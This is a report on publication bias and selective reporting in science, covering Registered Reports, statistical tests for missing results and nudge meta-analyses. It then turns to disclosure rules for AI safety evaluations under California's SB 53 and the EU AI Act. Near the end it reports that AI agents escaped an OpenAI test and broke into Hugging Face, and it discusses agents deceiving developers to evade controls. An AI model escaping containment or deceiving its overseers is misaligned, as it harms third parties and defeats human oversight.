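Psychologists have a closer equivalent of mandatory disclosure in the Registered Report, a type of journal article. Authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting any data, and reviewers judge the plan. A journal that accepts the plan guarantees to publish the final paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow it. *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that the format began in 2013 at the journal *Cortex* and that more than 300 journals now offer it. Authors may add unplanned analyses but cannot present them as part of the original plan.

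Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

*Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a similar finding by Allen and Mehler, that 60% of the results in Registered Reports were null, five times the rate in regular articles.

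If selective publication alone explained the gap, positive studies would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as other studies. This follows from the formula in the first section, because the odds of a positive result are 24 to 1 in the ordinary papers and about 0.8 to 1 in the Registered Reports. In the archive of survey experiments that Franco and colleagues studied, strong results were only about three times as likely as null ones to reach a journal. A threefold difference would raise the Registered Reports' success rate from 44% to about 70%, which would account for half of the gap.

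Besides preventing selective publication, the format rules out p-hacking and rewriting the hypothesis to fit the data, because authors commit to a hypothesis and an analysis in advance. The 52-point gap therefore measures the combined effect of selective publication, p-hacking and rewritten hypotheses, plus any difference between the hypotheses that authors test in the two formats.

### Do authors send riskier hypotheses?

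Registered Reports may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true than those in ordinary articles. An author who expects a clear success can publish it in an ordinary journal without waiting for reviewers to approve the plan, while an author with a doubtful hypothesis gains much more from a guarantee of publication. Researchers also use Registered Reports to repeat earlier studies, often because they doubt the original result. In the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, and the success rate of Registered Reports rose only to 50%. Replications therefore explain little of the gap between Registered Reports and ordinary articles, but the original hypotheses could still differ.

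A simple calculation limits how much riskier hypotheses can explain. Let h be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects a true effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, an honest literature has

success rate = h × power + (1 − h) × 0.05

Researchers usually plan for 80% power. DellaVigna and Linos found that 240 of the 267 trials that stated a target in advance on the economists' registry used this figure. At 80% power, a 44% success rate means that about half of the hypotheses were true. Even if every hypothesis were true, the rate could not exceed 80%, which is below the 96% in ordinary papers. If psychologists tested only true hypotheses in ordinary papers, that would explain at most 36 points of the 52-point gap. The other 16 would need another explanation, unless ordinary studies have much more power than researchers usually plan for.

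*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, about half of them by the same leading authors or from the same journal. The researchers found no difference in novelty or creativity, and rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous. This is some direct evidence against the idea that the format attracts unusual research questions. But an unoriginal hypothesis can easily be false, so similar novelty doesn't show that the hypotheses were equally likely to be true. In a better test, experts would see the hypotheses from both kinds of paper without the results and estimate how likely each was to be supported.

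If psychic powers do not exist, every hypothesis that predicts them is equally false, so parapsychologists could hardly choose riskier hypotheses for some studies than for others. A parapsychology journal accepted some studies based on their plans decades before *Cortex* did. *Registered reports*, an analysis of its archive, found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in these papers were significant (11 of 131), compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers (66 of 232). Chance would produce 5%, which is within the first figure's margin of error but far below the second figure. The topics of the studies did not explain the difference. However, authors who volunteered their plans may also have run more careful experiments, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

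Registered Reports can also go unpublished. The journal is bound by its guarantee, but authors may still withdraw a paper or leave it unfinished after seeing a disappointing result. If they do, the true success rate is lower than 44%, and the comparison understates the distortion in ordinary papers.

### Registration without a guarantee of publication

Most researchers who record their plans in advance get no such promise. Economists can enter a trial in the American Economic Association's registry, with or without a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them. Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, tested whether either makes a difference. They collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in leading economics journals and looked for a suspicious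 surplus of barely significant results.

Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking or selective publication, but trials with a pre-analysis plan showed less evidence of both. They explain that many registry entries have no plan, or one too vague to restrict what researchers do once they have the data. An author who registers only a topic and a broad outcome, such as "household welfare", can still choose among dozens of measurements.

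The registry's own records support this explanation. In their supplement, DellaVigna and Linos count 3,379 trials in the registry in March 2020. Researchers had registered only 1,315 of them (39%) before the intervention began. For 555 of these, they had filled in the optional field for the smallest effect the trial could detect. Late registration gives readers little assurance that authors chose the main outcome before seeing any results.

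Brodeur and colleagues did not assign plans at random. Economists who write detailed plans may be more careful, or have larger budgets and better data, and might have produced fewer suspicious results even without a plan. The comparison also covers only published trials, and a plan does not oblige anyone to publish a failure. The results are better evidence that registration alone does little to prevent suspicious results than that a detailed plan prevents them.

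Comparisons in psychology are less clear. *Preregistration in practice* describes a study by Schäfer and Schwarz in which 64% of the results in preregistered papers were positive, compared with 79% in other papers, and the median effect size was 0.16 instead of 0.36. Toth and colleagues found that 48% of results were positive in preregistered papers and 66% in others. These gaps of 15 and 18 points are much smaller than the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found. A promise of publication might therefore reduce the share of positive results more than a registered plan does, but the two studies with smaller gaps also included some Registered Reports. The success rates for ordinary papers also differ so much across the three studies, from 66% to 96%, that the researchers cannot have been counting the same things. When Schäfer and Schwarz separated the two kinds of preregistered paper, the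 average effects were similar, at 0.18 for Registered Reports and 0.22 for the others.

### Journals that ask for null results

Editors can also change what they publish without asking authors for a plan. In February 2015, the editors of eight health economics journals issued a statement reminding referees that a sound study could merit publication whether or not it found a significant effect. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur (2020), in *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, used the statement as a natural experiment. They compared the change in what these journals published with the change in journals that had made no such statement, a difference-in-differences design that the studies of drug trials lacked. They also wrote their analysis plan in advance.

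Blanco-Perez and Brodeur estimate that the statement reduced the share of significant tests by 18 percentage points. This is a large effect for a nonbinding reminder. It suggests that some null results were missing because authors and referees expected editors to reject them, as 15 of the researchers who wrote to Franco and colleagues said.

The comparison could mislead if authors moved papers between journals. Suppose 100 null results would have been split equally between the eight journals and their rivals, but the statement led authors to send ten of them to the eight journals instead of the rivals. The eight would print 60 and the rivals 40. The difference-in-differences would show a gain of 20, although the total number of published null results would still be 100. To find out whether the statement led journals to publish results that would otherwise have stayed unpublished, researchers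 would need a list of the studies that economists had completed, including those they never submitted.

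## Statistical tests that use only the reported results

Most fields have neither a complete record of the studies conducted nor a comparable set of studies that researchers had to report regardless of the results. Tests for selective publication in these fields have to compare the reported results with the pattern expected if there were no selection. Some methods examine how estimated effects vary with study size, while others check for too many results just past the significance threshold. All of them depend on assumptions about the unreported studies.

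### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Estimates vary more among small studies than among large ones, so if studies are published whatever their results, the points form a roughly symmetrical funnel around the average effect. If researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel's wide end will be missing.

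Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.3 and journals publish only statistically significant benefits. A study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an estimate above 0.196 to be published, which it will get 85% of the time, and published studies of this size will average 0.327. If the standard error is 0.2, the estimate must exceed 0.392. That will happen only 32% of the time, and the published estimates will average 0.522. The treatment will seem to work better in small studies than in large ones, although its true effect is the same.

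Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a straight line to the points, giving more weight to the precise studies:

effect = c + k × standard error

If k differs significantly from zero, the funnel is lopsided. The test assumes that small and large studies measure equally large true effects, which is often doubtful. *Exploring and accounting for publication bias in mental health* gives the example of a treatment that works best in high-risk patients. Such patients are hard to recruit, so trials in them tend to be small, and the funnel will be lopsided even if journals publish every trial. Selective outcome reporting and chance can also make a funnel lopsided, so statisticians prefer to call the pattern a small-study effect.

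The test can also miss selection. If true effects are spread evenly around zero and journals publish only significant results, in either direction, the funnel loses its middle but stays symmetrical, so the fitted line will be flat no matter how many studies are missing.

A contour-enhanced funnel plot marks the region where results are not significant. Selective publication is a likely cause of a gap in that region, while a gap where results would have been significant probably has another cause. But Mavridis and Salanti point out that a gap in the non-significant region does not prove that anyone ran the missing studies.

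The trim-and-fill method is meant to correct a lopsided funnel plot. It removes the most extreme small studies until the plot is symmetrical, averages the rest to find a new centre, then puts the removed studies back along with imaginary mirror images of them. The number of imaginary studies is an estimate of how many are missing. The method assumes that only selective publication can make a funnel lopsided, and simulations have shown that it performs badly when true effects vary a lot between studies.

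### Counting results on either side of the threshold

Gerber and Malhotra (2008), in *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?*, introduced the caliper test, which ignores effect sizes and uses only z-statistics close to the significance threshold of 1.96. Researchers choose a narrow band around the threshold and count the results in its upper and lower halves. According to Replicability Index's *Caliper Test*, the key assumption is that an honest literature would have about as many results just above the threshold as just below it. If 30 of the 40 results in a band are above the threshold, the chance of a surplus at least that large under this assumption is about 0.1%, the same as the chance of getting 30 or more heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin.

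Gerber and Malhotra applied the test to two leading political science journals, the *American Political Science Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*. They could reject the hypothesis of no publication bias at the level of 1 in 32 billion. The surplus is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but that figure doesn't measure how many results were missing. They defined publication bias to include any practice that biases published estimates, because one cannot tell from the counts whether a researcher hid a z-statistic of 1.9 or reanalyzed the data until it became 2.0.

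The assumption of equal counts is an approximation that gets worse as the band widens. If every study has a true effect of three standard errors, z-statistics become more common as they approach 3. Even without selection, 60% of results between 1.56 and 2.36 would then fall above the threshold, so a large enough sample would wrongly suggest selection. If no effects exist, z-statistics become rarer as they move away from zero, and only 32% of unselected results in the same band would fall above the threshold. The two counts would then be nearly equal even if journals were twice as likely to publish significant results as other results. A narrower band reduces both errors but contains fewer results.

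One way to look for selective publication is to check for a jump in the distribution of published z-statistics exactly at the significance threshold. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy show that without selection or altered results, z-statistics follow a mixture of bell curves, one for each true effect, and such a mixture is always smooth. If the published distribution is twice as high just above 1.96 as just below it, and nobody has altered the results, the publication probability must also double there. The test would miss selection by editors who prefer larger z-statistics without treating 1.96 as special, because the publication probability would then rise gradually.

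### The p-curve

The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed in 2014, uses only significant results, so it doesn't matter how many non-significant ones are missing. If an effect does not exist, every p-value is equally likely, and half of the p-values below 0.05 will also be below 0.025. If the effect is real, very small p-values are more common. The share below 0.025 is about 63% when the true effect equals one standard error, and about 89% when studies have 80% power. A simple form of the test checks whether more than half of the significant results have p-values below 0.025.

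This works if journals are equally willing to publish all significant results and researchers do not p-hack. Some kinds of p-hacking are easy to spot. A researcher who adjusts an analysis until the p-value slips below 0.05, and then stops, produces a surplus of values such as 0.04. But suppose a researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes, none of which the treatment affects, and reports the one with the smallest p-value. Among the significant results that such researchers report, about 56% will have p-values below 0.025:

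(1 − 0.975¹⁰) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 0.224 / 0.401 = 0.56

A reader would take this for a weak but real effect.

The p-curve also cannot show how much selection has occurred, because a field that publishes all its null results and a field that publishes none can have identical curves. It is more useful for deciding whether a set of significant findings contains any real effects, but a few strong effects can skew the curve even when most of the findings are false.

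Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used text mining to collect p-values from articles across many disciplines. They concluded that p-hacking is widespread but probably has only a weak influence on the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In a commentary, Botella and Suero (2020) noted that the distributions of p-values looked strikingly similar in very different disciplines. This is surprising because the shape of each distribution should depend on the size of the effects in that field. Pooling thousands of unrelated hypotheses may have hidden the differences.

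### Selection models

Selection models, like the one that DellaVigna and Linos fitted to the journal trials of nudges, start from the first section's formula for the distribution of published results. That formula follows from counting studies. Suppose researchers complete N studies, and let f(z) be the distribution of their z-statistics. About N × f(z) × w of the studies have z-statistics in a narrow band of width w. Journals publish a share p(z) of these, or N × f(z) × p(z) × w studies. If p̄ is the average publication probability over all completed studies, journals publish N × p̄ studies in total. The proportion of published studies in the band, divided by its width, is therefore

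published density at z = p(z) × f(z) / p̄

Dividing by p̄ rescales the curve so that the proportions add up to 1.

The formula explains a figure from the first section: if the true z-statistics average 1 and journals publish only those above 1.96, the published ones average about 2.5. The threshold is 0.96 above the true average, and 16.85% of studies exceed it, so p̄ = 0.1685. The average of the part of a bell curve that lies above a threshold equals the original average plus the height of the standard curve at the threshold divided by the share above it:

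published average = 1 + 0.2516 / 0.1685 = 2.49

If journals also published one in ten of the other results, the published average would fall to 1.90.

Someone who knows the publication rule can run the calculation backwards, but small differences in the published average correspond to large differences in the true one:

| True average z | Published average z |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 2.77 |
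| 3 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 4.05 |

When the true average is 1, the average of 25 published studies has a standard error of about 0.09. A reader who saw a published average of 2.49 could not rule out any true average between about −0.2 and 1.7, even if they knew the publication rule exactly. Selective publication has removed most of the information that would distinguish a weak effect from none, and a correction cannot recover it, though it can account for the uncertainty.

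### Estimating the publication probability

Readers seldom know the publication rule, so they have to estimate it. Andrews and Kasy prove that, under certain assumptions, they can do this with either of two kinds of data.

One kind comes from projects that repeat a set of published experiments. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments twice, with samples of the same size. By symmetry, the number of pairs in which only the original is significant should be about the same as the number in which only the repeat is. Say there are 200 of each. If journals publish every significant original and a tenth of the others, the published originals will include 200 of the first kind of pair and only 20 of the second. The ratio of 10 to 1 equals the ratio of the publication probabilities. In general, for any two results x and y,

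(pairs with original x and repeat y) / (pairs with original y and repeat x) = p(x) / p(y)

This argument holds only if researchers report the repeats whatever they find. It also shows why the method can recover publication probabilities only up to scale. If journals published half of the significant originals and a twentieth of the others, the counts would be 100 and 10, and the ratio would still be 10 to 1. We therefore cannot tell from the published record how many studies are missing. The ratio is enough to correct a published estimate, but counting the missing studies requires other data, such as a registry of all the studies researchers started.

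The asymmetry between the two kinds of pair is better evidence of selection than a low replication rate, which low power alone can produce. If the true effect in every study in a field is one standard error, only about 17% of significant results will be significant in the same direction when the study is repeated, even if journals publish everything.

The other kind of data is a set of published studies with different standard errors. If large and small studies measure similar effects, the small studies should give the same distribution of estimates as the large ones, with extra random noise of a known size. Andrews and Kasy find the publication probabilities that best explain how the published small studies differ from this prediction. The method relies on the same assumption as Egger's test but uses the whole distribution of results instead of fitting a straight line.

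They tried both methods on 18 economics laboratory experiments, all those of a certain type that two leading journals published between 2011 and 2014. Using the repeats, they estimated that a non-significant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. Using only the original articles, they estimated 3.8%. The close agreement supports the second method, although both estimates are imprecise. The margin of error around the first runs from zero to about 8%, which would be a ratio of 12 to 1.

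These ratios are far higher than the 3 to 1 ratio among the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues followed, partly because the estimated probability is that of a result being published and then chosen for replication. The replication team chose the most important significant finding in each article, so a null result had little chance of being chosen.

Other literatures show less selection. Andrews and Kasy estimate that studies finding a significant loss of jobs from minimum wages were about three times as likely to be published as studies with non-significant results. In research on whether mass deworming increases children's weight, non-significant results seemed more likely to be included, but the data were consistent with no selection.

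Researchers can use an estimated publication rule to correct individual findings. Andrews and Kasy find the true effect that would make the published result the median of published results. In the one-sided example, this reduces a published z-statistic of 2.5 to about 1.5. When they applied their estimated rule to the 18 economics experiments, 12 of the corrected 95% confidence intervals included zero, compared with two of the original ones. The corrected estimates were fairly close to the results of the repeats, but this is a weak test because Andrews and Kasy had used those repeats to help estimate the rule.

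### Applying the tests to a compulsory registry

These methods can also show whether sponsors select what they report when the law requires them to report everything. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) uses 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, converted to z-statistics. It compares phase II trials, which usually have few patients, with phase III trials, which are larger and carry the most weight when the FDA decides whether to approve a drug.

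Adda and colleagues found no spike just above 1.96, whereas earlier studies of academic journals had found one. Sponsors therefore do not appear to have widely inflated results just enough to reach significance. In phase III trials by smaller companies, however, the distribution jumped at 1.96 and stayed higher beyond it. Adda and colleagues think this pattern suggests that some companies concealed non-significant results. Trials by universities, government agencies and the ten largest companies showed no statistically significant jump.

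Colgate-Palmolive reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently because it entered the threshold instead of the calculated value. Adda and colleagues excluded the company because its entries alone would have produced a substantial spike at 1.96.

Among company trials, 45.7% of phase II results and 70.6% of phase III results were significant. For universities and government agencies, the share was about 35% in both phases. The rise among companies could mean that they manipulated or hid phase III results, but companies also have a good reason to drop drugs that perform badly in phase II. Suppose 45 of 100 drugs have significant phase II results, and companies continue with 40% of those drugs and 20% of the rest. Then 18 successful drugs and 11 unsuccessful ones will enter phase III. If every drug performs as it did before, 62% of phase III results will be significant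 without any manipulation.

To separate the two explanations, Adda and colleagues read the phase II protocols and searched the registry for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They counted a drug as continued if the registry listed a phase III trial, with or without results, so a company could not affect this step by withholding bad phase III results. They then estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II z-statistic, the number of patients, the condition and other factors. They weighted each phase II result by its estimated chance of continuing to predict what share of phase III results should be significant.

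| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Explained by the choice of drugs to continue | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part for the largest companies could be due to chance. Smaller companies took more of their drugs into phase III, including many with weak phase II results, so their phase III trials should have succeeded less often than they did.

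The prediction assumes that a drug's expected z-statistic in phase III equals that of a similar phase II trial, which could be wrong in either direction. Quadrupling the number of patients doubles the expected z-statistic of a drug that works, so some of the unexplained successes may not come from selective reporting. But companies continue with drugs partly because of lucky phase II results, and that luck should not carry over to phase III. Adda and colleagues found a much smaller rise for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, and no meaningful jump at 1.96. This makes it more likely that incentives influenced what companies reported for their primary outcomes.

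Companies may have withheld some of the missing results legally, under the exemption for older trials of drugs that the FDA never approved. Without a legal requirement, a small company with one failed drug had little reason to post its results. The tests can suggest that results are missing but cannot show whether a sponsor broke the law.

### Checking the corrections against known answers

Researchers can test a correction for publication bias by applying it to published studies from a field where the complete results are known. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009) did this in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, using the antidepressant trials that Turner had traced in the FDA's files. They applied contour-enhanced funnel plots, Egger's test, trim-and-fill and a regression-based correction to the journal articles, and compared the results with the FDA's data. The funnel plot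 of the journal articles was severely lopsided.

Mavridis and Salanti later used the same trials to compare three corrections: trim-and-fill, a selection model, and an extension of Egger's line to a standard error of zero, which estimates what an infinitely large trial would find. The selection model required assumptions about how often journals publish trials of different sizes, so they asked nine psychiatrists. On average, the psychiatrists estimated that a trial with 40 patients per group had a 35% to 45% chance of publication, and that one with 400 per group had a 75% to 85% chance.

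| Method | Effect size from journal articles | Effect size from the FDA's complete file |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Egger's line extended to zero | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Selection model | 0.35 | 0.28 |

A perfect correction would have lowered the estimate from 0.41 to 0.31. Trim-and-fill and the selection model each removed about half of the exaggeration, while Egger's line subtracted nearly three times as much as it should have. A reader with only the articles would have had no good way to choose among estimates from 0.13 to 0.36.

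The two milder corrections may have fallen short because they are designed to deal with missing trials. They use each published estimate as reported, so they cannot correct for articles that present trials too favourably. In Turner's data, missing trials accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.10 exaggeration, and such articles accounted for the rest.

Egger's line overcorrected because the relationship between published effects and standard errors is curved. Selection hardly affects large studies, so the curve is almost flat near zero standard error and rises more steeply as studies get smaller. In the earlier example with a true effect of 0.3, published studies averaged 0.327 at a standard error of 0.1 and 0.522 at 0.2. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 0.13 at zero standard error, less than half the true value. Moreno and colleagues' regression uses the square of the standard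 error, which makes the curve flatter near zero and gives an estimate of 0.26 from the same two points.

The right-hand column of the table shows how the methods behave when nothing is missing. All three lowered an estimate that needed no correction, and trim-and-fill added eight imputed trials to the complete file. Egger's test was correct for both sets of data at the usual threshold, finding clear asymmetry in the articles and no significant asymmetry in the complete file (p = 0.10).

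One set of drug trials cannot show how well these methods work in general. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, devised a broader check. In a multiple-laboratory replication, many research groups run the same experiment from a preregistered plan, then pool and report the results whatever they are. This gives a precise estimate free of selective publication. Kvarven and colleagues compared such replications with 15 meta-analyses on the same topics and found that the two kinds of estimate differed significantly. They note that researchers can test a proposed correction by checking whether it brings the meta-analyses' estimates closer to those of the replications.

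The results of a meta-analysis and a replication can differ for reasons other than selection. A meta-analysis averages many versions of an experiment, while a replication project repeats only one, perhaps with different participants or in a different decade. If the effect in that version was unusually weak, even a perfect correction for selection would leave a gap. This is less of a problem for the antidepressants, because the articles and the FDA's file describe the same trials. The replications, however, cover many topics, so a method that works on most of them is less likely to have succeeded by luck.

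### Do nudges work after correction?

Research on nudges shows how a correction and a complete record can appear to contradict each other. Mertens and colleagues (2022) concluded from a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies that nudges are effective. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data, and the correction reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Yet DellaVigna and Linos analyzed the complete record of American nudge units and found a clearly positive average effect of 1.4 percentage points.

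Much of the contradiction disappears when the two results are on the same scale. Compliance in the units' control groups was about 17%, and a yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of √(0.17 × 0.83), or 0.376. A rise of 1.4 percentage points is therefore about 0.04 standard deviations, the same as Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate. DellaVigna and Linos's corrected figure for the journal trials, 3.1 points, is about 0.07 standard deviations, which is also within Maier and colleagues' range.

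The conclusions differ mainly because the nudge units' data are far more precise. Their trials, with 23.6 million participants, can distinguish an effect of 0.04 from zero, which a corrected set of journal articles cannot do. Maier and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For nudges overall, the factor was 0.95, so the data fitted no average effect about as well as they fitted one. The title's "no evidence" is accurate in this sense, but it doesn't mean there is evidence that nudges do nothing. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected effect rose to 0.11, and the evidence weakly favoured a real effect, by about three to one.

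Their method may also push small effects towards zero. It combines selection models with regressions of effects on standard errors, and gives more weight to models that predict the data better. Some of these models assume the average effect is exactly zero. If the two hypotheses started with equal weight, a Bayes factor of 0.95 leaves about half the weight on zero, so the estimate from the models that allow for an effect must have been about 0.08. The method also includes regressions related to the one that overcorrected the antidepressant data, but it does not rely on them alone.

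The findings still disagree about nudges that provide information. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for these nudges, with a Bayes factor of 34 and a range that rounds to zero at both ends. Yet more than half of the nudge units' nudges simplified or added information, and the units' average effect was still positive. Maier and colleagues' main analysis treated several results from one study as independent, which can make a range too narrow. With one result per study, the range widened to between 0 and 0.07, which includes the nudge units' effect. The two groups also define their categories differently, and an informative letter about an overdue fine may work better than the average leaflet.

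Some nudges can work well even when the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found evidence that effects varied in every area except finance. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) responded to the same meta-analysis in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They disputed that nudges have large effects everywhere and emphasized the need to learn when they work.

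The nudge units' figure also depends on the assumption that there was no selective reporting. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* notes that DellaVigna and Linos assumed this because they had the units' comprehensive record of trials. Such a record prevents anyone from hiding a whole trial, but it does not by itself prevent staff from choosing a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. If they did not, a government that sends a million reminder letters can expect about 14,000 more people to respond, which may easily justify the cost. The corrected journal results leave open whether nudges have an effect of that size, which would be almost invisible in them.

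## What AI developers must disclose about safety evaluations

Outsiders have no record of AI developers' safety evaluations comparable to the nudge units' record of their trials. Until August 2025, developers in Europe and the United States disclosed evaluation results voluntarily. European Union rules for the most powerful models took effect that month, and a California law followed in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

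### System cards and company promises

Most frontier developers publish a system card when they release a major model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model. The reports were to cover the companies' safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available, and companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

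At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A framework describes the severe risks a developer tests for, the results it would consider too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces them.

Nobody could fine a developer for breaking these promises. Developers chose which evaluations to run, which to report and when to report them, and some system cards appeared weeks after the models they described. When a card omits an evaluation, readers cannot tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test, which is the same problem buyers face with sellers in Dye's model.

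In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters also reports that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

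### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required independent audits from 2030.

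AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

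A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

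Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but it need only contain basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. They do not have to report evaluation results.

The reporting duty also covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers do not have to report evaluations of other harms, such as whether a chatbot encourages users to hurt themselves, however bad the results.

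All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The definition is narrow. A cyberattack by escaped agents that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would probably count only if the agents had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

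Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule helps an investigator find out what a developer deleted from a report, but not which evaluations the developer never included, because the law contains no general duty to keep those results.

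Large developers that break these rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Summaries or a full list

SB 53 requires developers to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks, but not to list every evaluation they run. Since developers write their own frameworks, they have considerable control over what counts as an assessment.

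Suppose a developer runs 40 tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under its framework, it bases its formal assessment on ten of them, one of which gives an alarming result. The developer must summarize the assessment and its results, but it can leave out the other 30 tests, so readers won't know they exist. It may also be able to summarize the ten tests in a single overall judgment, without giving each score.

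The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not claim that all ten tests were reassuring. If it reported only that the model's overall risk was low, a court would have to decide whether leaving out the alarming result made the report misleading. The developer could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time.

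A published framework gives readers some of the protection that clinical trial registration does. If a developer raises the level of risk it will accept, it must announce and explain the change. But a registry entry names a trial's primary outcome, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds. A framework can meet that requirement without naming the tests or the failing scores, so selective outcome reporting remains possible.

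The public reporting requirement also applies only to models that are released. If a developer tests a model, finds it too dangerous and never offers it to outsiders, it does not have to publish anything about those tests. American drug companies had a similar exemption until 2017 for drugs that never won approval. If the developer uses the unreleased model internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that use, but the public will not see them.

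### How much the law adds to existing system cards

SB 53 allows a developer to put the required information in a system card, so a company whose cards already summarized its tests for catastrophic risk could keep publishing much the same document.

The main change for such a company is that it can now be penalized for a late card, a misleading statement, or a failure to follow its own framework. It also has to report on internal use, which few outsiders could previously learn about. The law should affect published results more at companies that used to release little. In the statute's findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but complained that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

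This makes it hard to predict from the law's text alone how much effect it will have. If the system cards of early 2026 resemble those of 2025, the companies may already have been disclosing what the law requires, or the requirement to summarize may have been too loose to change what they disclose.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

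Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and keep technical documentation that describes their evaluation strategies and results in detail. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

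The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Signatories must send the AI Office a safety and security report on each model, usually before release. The report explains how they ran and scored their evaluations, gives the results, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If developers chose the samples themselves, they could show only the model's best behaviour.

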